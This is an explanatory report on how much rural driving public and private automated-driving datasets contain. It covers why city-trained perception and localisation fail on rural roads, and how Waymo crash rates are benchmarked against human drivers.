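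The URScenes labels support three tasks. In 3D object detection, a model draws a box around each object, and in tracking, it follows the same object over time. In occupancy prediction, it divides the surrounding space into small blocks and predicts which ones are filled. Occupancy prediction is useful on rough roads because a model can mark a heap of earth as solid without a named class for it. URScenes also includes tools that convert its data into the nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo formats, so researchers can test existing models on it with little extra work.

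The dataset's description lists eight conditions, which are rain, snow, fog, dust, glare, night, cloud and sun. These cover weather and light but do not distinguish a gravel lane from a quarry road. If the scenes were split evenly, each condition would have 59 scenes, or just under half an hour of data. That could be enough for a first test of whether dust makes a detector less accurate, but probably too little to separate the effects of dust from those of road type.

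Other "unstructured" datasets are further from ordinary rural driving. *UnsOcc* (2026) tests its model on recordings from several open-pit mines in China, which include muddy and rugged ground. *IDD-3D* (2022) uses "unstructured" for Indian roads with unconstrained traffic, and notes that earlier collections of unstructured scenes mostly lacked 3D data or came from off-road driving. *Scene as Occupancy and Reconstruction* (2025) calls datasets for unstructured scenes "exceedingly rare" and describes such scenes in terms of irregular obstacles and uneven surfaces. Data from mines and crowded Indian roads can help a model learn to handle mud or mixed traffic, but it doesn't show how the model handles a blind bend on a public road at 55 mph.

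A few newer datasets explicitly include rural roads. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) includes forest and farm routes with long stretches of dirt or gravel, and *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) covers routes ranging from paved county roads to field paths in Weishi County, Henan.

### Frames, hours and distance

A dataset that is larger by one measure may be smaller by another. nuScenes has more hours of driving than the Argoverse 2 sensor dataset, 5.6 compared with 4.2. But Argoverse 2 covers six cities instead of two, and its nine cameras each took 20 pictures a second, so it has about 2.7 million camera images compared with 1.4 million in nuScenes. BDD100K has about 200 times as many hours as nuScenes but only 2.5 times as many frames labelled for object detection (100,000), because only one frame per clip has these labels.

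The distance a dataset covers in a given recording time also depends on driving speed. PREVENTION covers 540 km in 5.9 hours, an average of about 91 km/h. At an average of 20 km/h in city traffic, a car would cover about 118 km in the same time.

These differences can change the rural share of a single dataset. Suppose a team records 10 hours on a rural road at 80 km/h and 90 hours in cities at 25 km/h. The rural driving is 40 trips along the same 20 km of road in one county. The city driving covers 450 km of streets in four cities, each street driven five times. The team labels two frames per second, and a frame contains an average of 3 objects on the rural road and 30 in the cities.

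| Measure | Rural | City | Rural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, or labelled frames | 10 hours | 90 hours | 10% |
| Distance driven | 800 km | 2,250 km | 26% |
| Distinct road | 20 km | 450 km | 4% |
| Places | 1 county | 4 cities | 20% |
| Labelled objects | 216,000 | 19.4 million | 1% |

The team could truthfully report a rural share anywhere between 1% and 26%, depending on the measure. Distance is the right measure for comparing the dataset with traffic statistics. At these speeds, a dataset with 12% of its hours on rural roads would match the 31% rural share of US travel. The amount of distinct road indicates how many different bends, verges and junctions the dataset contains, and a 40th trip past the same farm adds little to that. For an object detector, the number of labelled objects may matter most, because the detector learns from them what a tractor or a cow looks like.

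The share of frames matters for another reason. In imitation learning, a model learns to copy the steering and speed of recorded drivers. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the standard formula, in which training minimises the average error over all recorded examples. If a fraction r of the examples is rural, that average is

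average error = (1 − r) × average urban error + r × average rural error

When r is 10%, a given reduction in urban error lowers the total nine times as much as the same reduction in rural error. If reducing one error would increase the other, training therefore favours reducing the urban error.

Common ways of comparing datasets make the rural share hard to see. The comparison table in *nuScenes* (2019) has columns for hours, images, labelled frames, boxes, night or rain, and location, but none for road type or distance. Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, reviewed 265 datasets and devised a score out of 100 for the influence of those used for perception:

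score = 60 × citations + 20 × data + 20 × diversity

The number of frames determines half of the data term, or up to 10 points. The diversity term combines weather, time of day, type of driving scene (such as urban or rural) and geographic spread. If these four count equally, the type of scene contributes at most 5 points. Citations contribute up to 60 points, which favours datasets that researchers already use.

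When a dataset's creators did not report one of these conditions, Liu and colleagues gave that condition the middle value if the creators claimed diverse conditions and the lowest value otherwise. This is a reasonable way to complete a score, but it can treat a condition as absent when it was only unreported. It also gives a higher score for a general claim of diversity that may not include any rural driving.

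### Why developers record in cities

Robotaxi companies need many passengers close together, and their cars record the roads they drive on. An older Popular Science article, *This self-driving car relies on spinning lasers to navigate down rural roads*, made this point about early services in places such as Phoenix, and it still holds. By June 2026 Waymo was operating in 11 large US metropolitan areas, according to Trucknews' *The sophistication of autonomous driving in the Permian Basin*, and Dagens PS lists Zagreb and London as the only European cities with robotaxis. People in the countryside may need robotaxis more. TaxiPoint, a British trade publication, points to sparse public transport and long distances to work and healthcare outside cities. But long distances also mean more driving without a passenger between trips.

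Mapping adds to the cost. Many automated vehicles compare what their sensors detect with a high-definition map, which records the position of lanes and kerbs in detail. Jalopnik's *New Study Seeks To Bring AVs To Uncharted Frontier*, another older article, says such maps are readily available in cities but nobody has made them for rural roads. The average rural lane in the US carries a fifth as much traffic as the average urban lane, so if mapping a mile of lane costs the same everywhere, the cost per vehicle that uses the map is about five times as high in the countryside.

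If a company pays annotators for each box they draw, an hour of empty rural road costs very little to label. But a developer who wants 10,000 labelled pedestrians will need far more hours of rural driving than city driving to find them. A fixed budget therefore buys more labelled objects in a city, even though each rural frame is cheaper to label.

The location of research groups may also play a part. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) cites a count of 191 datasets, of which 48 were recorded in Europe, half of those in Germany, and 40 in the United States. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, China, the United States and Germany account for 51 of 106 country entries, and Africa and South America have none. This helps explain why public data lacks unpaved African roads. It explains the general lack of country roads less well, because all three leading countries have plenty of them, and KITTI's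 creators reached some from Karlsruhe. Local interest probably matters as well as distance. The University of Iowa, in a largely rural state, leads ADS for Rural America, a project set up partly to publish rural driving data.

When later work reuses a dataset, it also keeps the original choice of roads. Thirteen of the 78 datasets examined by Huang and colleagues build on existing ones. OpenLane, for example, adds lane labels to 1,000 Waymo videos, and about 90% of those labels belong to three kinds of painted line. OpenLane's annotators could label the edge of a gravel road only where Waymo had filmed one. Researchers also have a reason to keep using familiar data, since a new method is easiest to compare with older ones on the same recordings.

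### Private recordings

Companies also use private data, which may contain much more rural driving than public datasets do. Makers of driver assistance systems can collect recordings from customers' cars on whatever roads they drive. If customers drove the national mix of roads, 31 of every 100 miles would be rural. A million miles of customer driving would include 310,000 rural miles, or about 6,200 hours at an average of 50 mph, more than five times the length of BDD100K. Large carmakers' customers drive many millions of miles.

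However, a training set contains only some of the miles that customers drive. A company cannot store and label every minute from every car, so it has to choose which clips to upload and which of those to use. It might choose clips in which the driver braked hard or took over from the software. On quiet roads, this rule could miss long stretches of ordinary driving but still capture many of the animals, potholes and missing road markings that cause trouble. The rural share of the training set could therefore be higher or lower than the rural share of customers' driving. Customers may also live disproportionately in cities and suburbs.

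Driverless trucks offer more direct evidence that an ADS can work on roads without markings. Atlas Energy Solutions uses Kodiak AI's technology to run 28 driverless heavy trucks that carry sand to well sites in the Permian Basin, an oil field in West Texas. Lauren Harper, Kodiak's chief of staff, said at a June 2026 webinar reported by Trucknews that the roads are narrow, carry two-way traffic, have no lane lines and often have ditches instead of shoulders. Cows and people also appear on them. Because the roads keep shifting, Kodiak cannot rely on a high-definition map.

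Kodiak's operation is a counterexample to the idea that automated driving requires painted lines and a detailed map. Lack of a map may make rural driving harder, but Kodiak operates without one. How far its experience applies to other rural roads is less certain, because the trucks haul one kind of cargo on one type of route in a single dry region, and may pass the same places many times a week. Such a fleet can log thousands of hours while encountering few new kinds of road. The operation also does not show how the software would handle a wooded two-lane highway in freezing rain.

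Harper says that anyone could rent a car and drive the same roads as the trucks, so an independent researcher could check some of this by filming the surface, measuring the lane width and watching the trucks pass. But the researcher could not tell from the roadside how many hours of recordings Kodiak used in training, how many of those hours came from other places, or how often the software made a mistake that caused no visible problem.

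Customers' cars are easier to test because researchers can obtain them. A team at the University of Queensland (2026) drove a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance system, daily for more than 100 days on Queensland roads. They logged over 500 events in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation in how it interpreted the road. They also found that the system often drove smoothly and with a precision that human drivers would struggle to match. The team has started a public archive of such events, White Box Autonomy.

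An archive of problems can show that a failure occurred, such as a car misreading a particular junction. Calculating a failure rate also requires the distance driven on each type of road, including the miles without problems. Even a reliable rate would not show what the training set contains. A car might fail on gravel because its developer had few gravel recordings, because annotators labelled them badly, or because dust covered a camera.

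An outsider would need access to a company's records to establish the rural share of its private data. Without releasing any video, the company could match the GPS position of each training clip to a road map and publish hours, distance, distinct kilometres and labelled objects for each road type. An independent auditor could check the totals against a random sample of clips.

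## What goes wrong when a city-trained system drives on rural roads?

A system developed on city streets can fail on a rural road because familiar objects may look different, some objects may be much more common than in training, others may fit no category in the software, or a cue the system relies on, such as a lane line, may be missing. The measured effects vary widely. In *Boreas Road Trip*, lidar positioning that was accurate to a few centimetres in the suburbs failed on two of three forest drives. A shuttle in Iowa drove itself for 99% of the miles on a gravel road after engineers had mapped the road in detail.

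### Four kinds of failure

An object can look different from the training examples and still mean the same thing. A stop sign on a city corner is usually clean and easy to see, while one at a farm crossroads may be faded or half covered by leaves. If the detector misses the sign, the car could cross a highway without stopping.

The mix of objects can change even if each object looks the same. A classifier in effect combines an object's appearance with how common that kind of object was in training. By Bayes' rule,

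probability of a tractor = (share of tractors × chance that a tractor looks like this) ÷ (sum of the same product over all classes)

Suppose 60% of tractors and 10% of trucks appear as the same blurred shape at long range. If the city training recordings contain one tractor for every 99 trucks, the probability that the shape is a tractor is about 6%. On a rural road where tractors make up 20% of the tractors and trucks, the probability is 60%. A model that keeps the city proportions will label the shape a truck, and the software may then predict that it is moving at highway speed. A car doing 55 mph closes a 150-metre gap to a 15 mph tractor in about eight seconds.

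The software has no class for some objects on rural roads. *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report* (Carney, 2024) describes the Iowa shuttle's encounter with a turkey running across a gravel road in May 2023. The bird appeared in the lidar data, but the software did not classify it, and the shuttle did not seem to brake or steer. Driving on may be the right response to a turkey, but it would be dangerous with a calf. Two weeks earlier, the shuttle had made the opposite mistake, braking and steering slightly for a cloud of dust from a passing tractor.

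Finally, a rural road may lack a cue that the system relies on. A system that locates itself by matching lidar scans to building fronts has little to match in open farmland, so it may misjudge its position on the road even if it detects every vehicle correctly.

### An unmarked road edge, from perception to planning

A car's camera software that was trained to detect painted lane lines can't rely on them on a gravel road, where the edge changes gradually from packed stone to loose stone to grass. The software may detect no lane or mistake a wheel rut or the edge of a shadow for the boundary.

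This perception error then affects localisation, the car's estimate of its own position. Rajamani, Alai and colleagues (2025) note in *Autonomous Vehicle Challenges for the US Rural Midwest* that cameras are the most common way to measure a car's position in its lane, and that automatic steering uses the distance to the lane lines as feedback. Without lines, the car has to rely on satellites, a map or its own measured motion. At 45 mph, an uncorrected heading error of one degree moves the car sideways by 35 cm every second. On a road 6.7 metres wide, a two-metre-wide car in the middle of its half has about 68 cm to spare on each side, so it would reach the edge of its half in about two seconds.

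The planner then chooses a path from the estimated position and lane boundaries. On gravel, even an accurate lane centre can be the wrong target. Carney (2024) explains in *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report* that people drive near the middle of gravel roads to avoid loose stone and soft shoulders, then slow down and move right for oncoming traffic. A planner that copies this behaviour needs an accurate estimate of where the road edge is. If the perception system places the edge 40 cm too far out, moving over for a truck could put the right wheels on the soft shoulder.

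The Iowa team bypassed the perception step by having the shuttle follow a high-definition map using satellite positioning. On the gravel road, engineers shifted the mapped lane centre about 18 inches to the left. On an unmarked paved road with a 45 mph limit, they added virtual speed limit signs to slow the shuttle for the curves and a blind hill. In ten drives in October 2022, the shuttle covered 99% of the miles on each road automatically. A vehicle can therefore follow a road without painted lines if people have already mapped where it should drive. These drives did not test the harder task of finding the edge of an unmapped road.

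Using a map also makes the satellite signal more important. On a night drive in May 2023, the shuttle's correction signal, which makes satellite positions accurate to centimetres, deteriorated. The shuttle drifted over the right lane boundary and onto the rumble strips, and the safety driver took over twice to steer it back. The lane lines were clearly visible, and an onboard camera was measuring the shuttle's distance from the lane centre. But the automation did not steer by the lines, so it could not correct the drift.

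### Vehicles with the wrong label

The most detailed measurements of how well models recognize unfamiliar objects compare continents rather than urban and rural areas. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tokas and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 10,547 images from Mapillary Vistas, a set of street images from six continents. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German city images. Each object was scored by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct outline, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1, and an object that the model misses or misclassifies scores 0.

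Scores for people and cars varied little between continents. For buses, the Swin-L model averaged 0.43 in Europe, 0.28 in North America and 0.17 in Africa. To find out why, Nair and colleagues merged cars, buses and trucks into one class and rescored the same outlines. The bus score rose to 0.54 in Europe and North America and to 0.52 in Africa. The model had outlined African buses almost as well as European ones but had called many of them cars. Nair and colleagues point out that minibuses, common in Africa, resemble large European cars or vans.

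Classification errors explained less of the difference for other vehicles. After merging, trucks still scored 0.45 in Africa and 0.55 in Europe. Across the five classes with large differences, merging reduced the variation between continents by 10% (bicycles) to 90% (buses). These percentages are for Swin-L's outlines, and other models gave different results. With a detector called Faster R-CNN, merging increased the variation for buses by 32%, because scores rose more in Africa and North America than in Europe. The African sample is also small, with 154 images containing 80 buses. The evidence that classification errors matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they matter.

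None of these results isolates rural roads. Images from different continents also differ in their vehicles and street layouts, and the study does not separate urban from rural images within a continent. The same problem affects an earlier result that Nair and colleagues cite, in which 3D detectors trained on German KITTI data did 36% worse on Waymo's US data because cars in the two places differ in size and shape. The type of error may carry over to rural roads, where a model could locate a combine harvester accurately but label it a truck.

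Nair and colleagues suggest using broader labels, such as "four-wheeler", when a model has to work in a new region. A broad label is enough for a vehicle to avoid hitting a parked harvester. It is less useful for predicting movement, because a horse-drawn buggy and a car both have four wheels but travel at very different speeds. In 20 drives, the Iowa shuttle met 38 horse-drawn buggies and 32 pieces of farm equipment, an average of 3.5 per drive, so a developer could not treat them as rare on that route.

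### Finding a position without buildings

*Boreas Road Trip* comes closest to isolating the effect of the road itself. It used one car, with the same main sensors and software settings, on nine routes. Developers had tuned most of the software almost exclusively on suburban and industrial roads. The software estimates position by geometry and is not a trained driving model, so the results show how well a design and its settings transfer, not the effect of missing training images.

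The main test was localisation, in which the software matches each scan to a map from an earlier drive. The table shows the average error against a reference position from satellite and inertial sensors. A run succeeds if its error is below three metres both along and across the road.

| Route | Lidar error along / across road | Successful lidar runs | Radar error along / across road | Successful radar runs |
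|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 4 cm / 2 cm | 9 of 9 | 10 cm / 7 cm | 9 of 9 |
| Industrial | 3 cm / 2 cm | 4 of 4 | 7 cm / 6 cm | 4 of 4 |
| Farm | 41 cm / 4 cm | 9 of 9 | 25 cm / 40 cm | 5 of 9 |
| Forest | 37 cm / 25 cm | 1 of 3 | 43 cm / 36 cm | 3 of 3 |

On the farm route, the lidar error along the road was about 13 times the average for the suburban and industrial routes, but the error across the road was only 4 cm. A car using lidar would have kept to its lane and misjudged its distance to the next bend by less than half a metre. Radar did much worse, with a 40 cm error across the road and four failed runs. The averages must leave out failed runs, since errors of more than three metres would push them far above the values shown, so they understate the difficulty on rural roads.

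The forest averages are less reliable because the reference positions differ by up to 40 cm between runs. This difference is too small to explain the two lidar failures, but three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

Conditions other than scenery also varied between the drives. The farm drives took place on two days a month apart, and the roadside vegetation and farm equipment changed substantially in between. On half of the farm drives, the researchers deliberately followed another car that raised dust. Average speeds were 38 km/h on the farm route and 52 km/h in the forest, compared with 22 to 27 km/h on the suburban and industrial routes.

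Some highways were harder than either rural route. Every lidar run failed in the tunnel and on the skyway, where long, repetitive walls give the software few distinctive features to match. The localisation tests exclude the city centre because the reference positions there are too inaccurate, but the odometry tests include it. Odometry estimates the car's movement from one scan to the next without a map. Lidar odometry drifted by 0.25% of the distance travelled in the city centre, 0.26% on the farm route and 0.56% in the forest.

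The result also depends on what the software measures. One radar method uses the Doppler effect to measure speed directly, so it relies less on the shapes around the car. Its drift averaged 0.45% on the rural routes and 0.40% on the suburban, industrial and urban ones. However, its developers had used early data from the same collection, which gave it an advantage over the other methods.

Satellite positioning works better on open rural roads than in city centres. Rajamani and colleagues drove an instrumented minivan in Minnesota and recorded at least 20 usable satellites along the whole of a rural main road, with an estimated error below 10 cm. In downtown Minneapolis, tall buildings blocked or reflected the signals, accurate corrections were unavailable about 40% of the time, and the estimated error sometimes exceeded a metre. These errors are predicted standard deviations and were not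 checked against an independent measurement. The researchers call for data from more rural locations.

Trees remove some of this advantage. On roads with tree cover, accurate corrections were unavailable about 20% of the time, and on one narrow road with dense trees the signal repeatedly dropped out for several seconds. These roads were suburban, so the study suggests that wooded rural roads would have the same problem but does not test this.

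Rajamani and colleagues simulated a loss of signal by switching off the satellite input, leaving lidar and motion sensors to estimate the position. The estimate drifted by about 0.2 metres after one second, 0.5 metres after five and 0.8 metres after ten. A sideways drift of 0.8 metres would take the car in the earlier example off the gravel. The researchers conclude that reliable lidar positioning needs a map made in advance. The software in *Boreas Road Trip* had such a map and still failed on some rural runs, so a map alone may not be enough where there is little but vegetation to match.

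Snow also causes errors. On the suburban route in *Boreas Road Trip*, the vertical lidar error was 3 cm when both the map and the drive came from clear days, but 19 cm when snowbanks had formed since the mapping drive. Rajamani and colleagues found that snow stays on lane markings much longer than in the wheel tracks. Comparing a snowy country road with a clear city street would therefore mix the effects of snow with those of road type.

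### Where safety drivers took over in Iowa

The University of Iowa's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America* describes the shuttle tests as a $7 million study of automation on fast rural roads, funded by the US Department of Transportation. The vehicle was a Ford Transit running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planner had a built-in limit of about 50 mph. When engineers raised it to about 67 mph, they had to find and change every other setting that depended on it.

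The final 20 drives took place in April and May 2023 on a 47-mile route with highways, gravel, small towns and part of Iowa City. Safety drivers chose to take over 259 times, about once every 3.7 miles, but most takeovers were brief, so automation still covered almost 99% of the miles. The system never disengaged on its own, and Carney reports no crashes or near crashes.

| Reason for takeover | Number | Share |
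|---|---|---|
| Turning with other vehicles approaching | 52 | 20% |
| Unsafe lane change | 32 | 12% |
| Parked vehicle in the lane | 27 | 10% |
| Parking | 20 | 8% |
| Pedestrians, buggies and other vulnerable road users | 16 | 6% |
| Abrupt braking for an unknown reason | 15 | 6% |
| Shuttle stopped in the middle of an intersection | 13 | 5% |
| Shuttle crossed a lane boundary or the centreline | 6 | 2% |
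| Gravel road | 1 | under 1% |
| Other reasons | 77 | 30% |

Turns into fast traffic were the largest problem. The shuttle completed the left turn from a stop sign onto a 55 mph highway in only 10 of 20 drives, compared with 19 of 20 for the left turn off the gravel road. Carney explains that the lidar sometimes detected approaching vehicles too late for the shuttle to turn safely. If a lidar reliably detects cars at 120 metres, a car doing 25 mph is almost 11 seconds away at that range, but a car doing 55 mph is less than five seconds away.

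Speed seems to matter more here than whether the road is rural. The shuttle also completed only 10 of 20 right turns onto a 55 mph stretch of highway in Iowa City. A city-trained system would encounter junctions with fast roads more often in rural areas, but it could also fail at them in a city.

The takeover counts do not give a rural failure rate, because Carney does not break them down by road type. They also depend on the safety drivers, since a cautious driver will take over for gaps in traffic that another would accept. Engineers had spent about two years mapping and adjusting the system for this one route, so the results reflect that preparation and do not show how city software would perform on its first rural drive.

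A similar $13.4 million project in Ohio also drew no conclusions about cause and effect from its disengagement data. TRC Inc., which runs a vehicle proving ground there, reports that students used machine learning to log each disengagement and the features present at the time.

### How to isolate the rural effect

None of these studies trains a model on city streets and tests it on rural roads in the same country. That experiment would need the same cameras and similar weather and light in both places. It would also need a second model with rural roads in its training set, because rural scenes may be harder for any model.

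Suppose researchers score both models by mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 1 that averages precision over recall levels and object classes. The city-trained model scores 0.60 on city roads and 0.45 on rural ones, while the second model scores 0.60 and 0.55. About 0.10 of the city-trained model's 0.15 drop is then due to its training data, and about 0.05 is due to rural roads being harder.

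The studies also leave out end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into steering and speed. Such a model doesn't need a list of object classes or an explicit lane boundary, so some of the failures described above would take a different form. It could still learn to steer by painted lines if nearly all its training roads had them. Engineers might also find it harder to tell whether a steering error came from missing the road edge or choosing a poor path.

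### Does sparse traffic make rural driving easier?

Rural roads have fewer vehicles, pedestrians and junctions per mile, which may make them easier for an automated system but also makes its failures in traffic harder to measure. On the Iowa gravel road, the shuttle met only two oncoming vehicles in the ten drives of October 2022. It passed a large truck automatically, but the safety driver took over when a pickup approached on a hilly S-curve in glare. Automation covered 99% of the miles but only one of the two encounters. Two encounters are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and at that frequency the team would need about 500 drives to observe 100 encounters.

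The argument concerns only one of the three factors that determine the risk:

deaths per mile = hazards per mile × share of hazards the system fails to handle × deaths per failure

Light traffic reduces the first factor, though not for every hazard. An empty road can still have a sharp bend, and most US rural deaths involve a vehicle leaving its lane or the road.

Higher speeds on rural roads lengthen stopping distances and make crashes more severe. With a one-second reaction time and hard braking, a car stops in about 20 metres from 25 mph and about 68 metres from 55 mph. On loose gravel, where tyres grip less, it might need 100 metres from 55 mph. The car also has 4.8 times as much kinetic energy at 55 mph as at 25 mph.

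For human drivers in Britain, rural roads other than motorways have fewer reported casualties per mile than urban roads but more deaths. *Automated Vehicles in Rural America* (2023), by Carney and two colleagues, cites a 62% higher risk of dying in a crash on a rural road than on an urban road for trips of the same length in 2020. It describes rural roads as having higher crash rates, but this figure covers only deaths and does not establish that crashes of all kinds are more frequent there.

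Whether quiet roads are safer for an ADS depends on its failure rate per hazard. Suppose the system meets five times as many hazards per mile in the city as in the country, but each failure in the country is three times as likely to kill someone. The death rates per mile are equal when the system's failure rate per hazard is about 1.7 times as high in the country (5 ÷ 3). If it fails to handle one hazard in 1,000 in the city, a rural failure rate of one in 600 would cancel the benefit of lighter traffic.

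## What can crash rates from city services say about rural safety?

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities, according to both the company and independent researchers. But that record comes from city streets, and no statistical adjustment can turn it into a rural crash rate. Nearly all of the evidence also comes from Waymo, because other operators publish few or no mileage figures.

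### Matching the human benchmark

Researchers compare an ADS with people by dividing its crash rate by a human benchmark:

difference = (ADS crash rate ÷ human benchmark) − 1

A result of −0.68 means 68% fewer crashes per mile than the human benchmark. That benchmark should cover the same type of vehicle on the same types of road in the same region. Otherwise the result partly measures the difference between the roads.

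In 2024, the death rate for human drivers was 1.01 per 100 million miles in urban areas and 1.19 nationally. An ADS that operated only in urban areas and matched the human rate there would look 15% safer than the national average (1.01 ÷ 1.19 = 0.85). Even an ADS that was 15% worse than urban drivers, at 1.16, would have a lower rate than the national average. Almost all of this apparent advantage arises because the national figure includes rural roads.

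A national benchmark for minor crashes can make a city fleet look worse than it is, because these crashes tend to be more frequent per mile in cities. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) found that automated vehicles tested in California were struck from behind at five times the national rate. Much of that difference could come from the large share of urban driving in the tests.

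Crash rates also vary by region. Waymo puts the human benchmark for injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its own San Francisco rate is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below Phoenix's. The preprint *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) puts the human injury crash rate on Atlanta's freeways at nearly 3.5 times the rate on Phoenix's.

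The same preprint lists six earlier benchmarks that used national police data for all vehicle types, including motorcycles and heavy trucks, although robotaxis are passenger cars. All six also counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An ADS fleet's crash rate includes each of its vehicles that crashes, so a fleet with the average rate of 3.3 would appear to crash 78% more often than human drivers if an analyst compared it with the crash count. Analysts also have to adjust the benchmark for crashes that people never report to police.

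### Adjusting for where the fleet drives

A county average can still be a poor match for a fleet that spends most of its time downtown. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, developed a method that adjusts for this:

1. Divide the county into cells, which averaged 1.27 square kilometres in their study.
2. For each cell, count the human-driven cars in police-reported crashes and estimate the miles people drove.
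3. Divide the count by the miles to get the cell's human crash rate.
4. Average the cell rates, weighting each one by the miles the ADS drove in that cell.

As a formula:

dynamic benchmark = sum over cells of (ADS miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ total ADS miles

The result is the crash rate people would have if they drove where the fleet drives and crashed at the human rate for each place. A made-up county with three areas shows the effect.

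| Area | Human miles | Human crashed vehicles | Human rate per million miles | ADS miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 200 million | 2,000 | 10 | 6 million |
| Suburbs | 700 million | 2,100 | 3 | 4 million |
| Farmland | 100 million | 400 | 4 | 0 |

The ordinary county rate is 4,500 crashed vehicles over a billion miles, or 4.5 per million miles. The dynamic benchmark is (6 × 10 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 4) ÷ 10, or 7.2 per million miles. If the ADS has 50 crashes in its 10 million miles, its rate of 5 per million miles is 11% above the county rate but 31% below the dynamic benchmark.

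Chen and colleagues applied the method to the 21.9 million driverless miles Waymo had logged by June 2024, using 2022 data on human drivers' crashes on roads other than freeways. The table shows how much the adjustment changed the human benchmark.

| Outcome | San Francisco | Maricopa County (Phoenix) | Los Angeles County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | +38% | +14% | +21% |
| Any injury | +38% | +19% | +34% |
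| Airbag deployment | +32% | +12% | +24% |
| Serious injury or death | +47% | +20% | −1% |
| Death | +10% | +16% | −7% |

The changes for fatal crashes are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For police-reported crashes in San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human benchmark from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. An ADS with 4 such crashes per million miles would be 32% below the benchmark before the adjustment and 50% below it after.

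The adjustment, which Waymo staff designed, usually favours Waymo, but its effect depends on where the cars drive and can be unfavourable. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with a low crash rate, so the adjustment lowered the benchmark at that stage. For an early fleet that drove only in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, it changed the benchmark for police-reported crashes by just 1%.

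The method would be harder to use on rural roads. The federal traffic file it relies on has no road-by-road counts for local roads or rural minor collectors. Chen and colleagues dropped cells without counts, which removed only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles. A service on farm roads could lose a large part of its mileage this way.

### Fatal crash rates in 50 urban areas

*High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by another Waymo team (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), compares human drivers' fatal crash rates across the 50 most populous US urban areas. The team combined data on fatal crashes in 2023 with federal traffic data and GPS records. Passenger vehicles in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 7.5 times the rate in Boston, which had the lowest rate of the 50. On average, the rate on surface streets (all roads except freeways) was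 2.3 times the rate on freeways.

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the crash rate on surface streets is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. A national average would overstate the risk in Boston about threefold and understate it in Memphis by the same factor.

The median rates in the 50 areas were generally below the national average, so the researchers infer that rural areas and smaller towns tend to have higher rates. NHTSA's death rates support this, but the difference between Memphis and Boston is far larger than the national difference between rural and urban roads. Rural rates also vary widely, so a national rural benchmark could be badly wrong for a service in one rural county.

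Crash rates also vary widely by time of day. Fatal crash rates on weekend nights were 6.2 times those during the day on weekdays. Waymo's fleet drives about four times as large a share of its miles overnight as people do, so a benchmark that ignores the hour makes the fleet look less safe than it is. In a comparison matched by place, day and hour, Waymo calculated that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than people would have had. Just over half of that difference (189 crashes) came between 8 pm and 4 am. But city streets are usually lit at those hours, and most rural deaths after dark happen on unlit roads.

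### How Waymo's cars compare with people

The main independent check is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). It used the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Because operators had to report even slight contact, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

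Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million on roads other than freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

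Waymo drove 56% of these miles in Phoenix, while people drove 43% of theirs there, so the overall comparison weights the cities differently. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

The choice of benchmark area matters much more in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used a human rate of 2.40 for the whole urban area, including Oakland. Chen and colleagues calculated 5.86 for San Francisco County and 8.08 after their adjustment. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is lower than all three, by 35%, 73% and 81% respectively. These percentages are only a rough guide because the two studies cover different years and vehicle types.

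Few of the crashes happened on roads like those where most rural deaths occur. None of Waymo's 64 crashes was on a road with a speed limit above 45 mph, and 60 were on roads with limits of 40 mph or less. This doesn't show that the cars are safe at higher speeds, because according to Chen and colleagues, Waymo's ODD in June 2024 only covered roads with limits up to 50 mph, which left out the 55 mph highways common in the countryside.

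The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is weak evidence about the risk of death. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none.

Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. It uses the dynamic benchmark method and advises against comparing its cars with a national average. It does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison. The results cover only surface streets because Waymo's freeway mileage is still limited.

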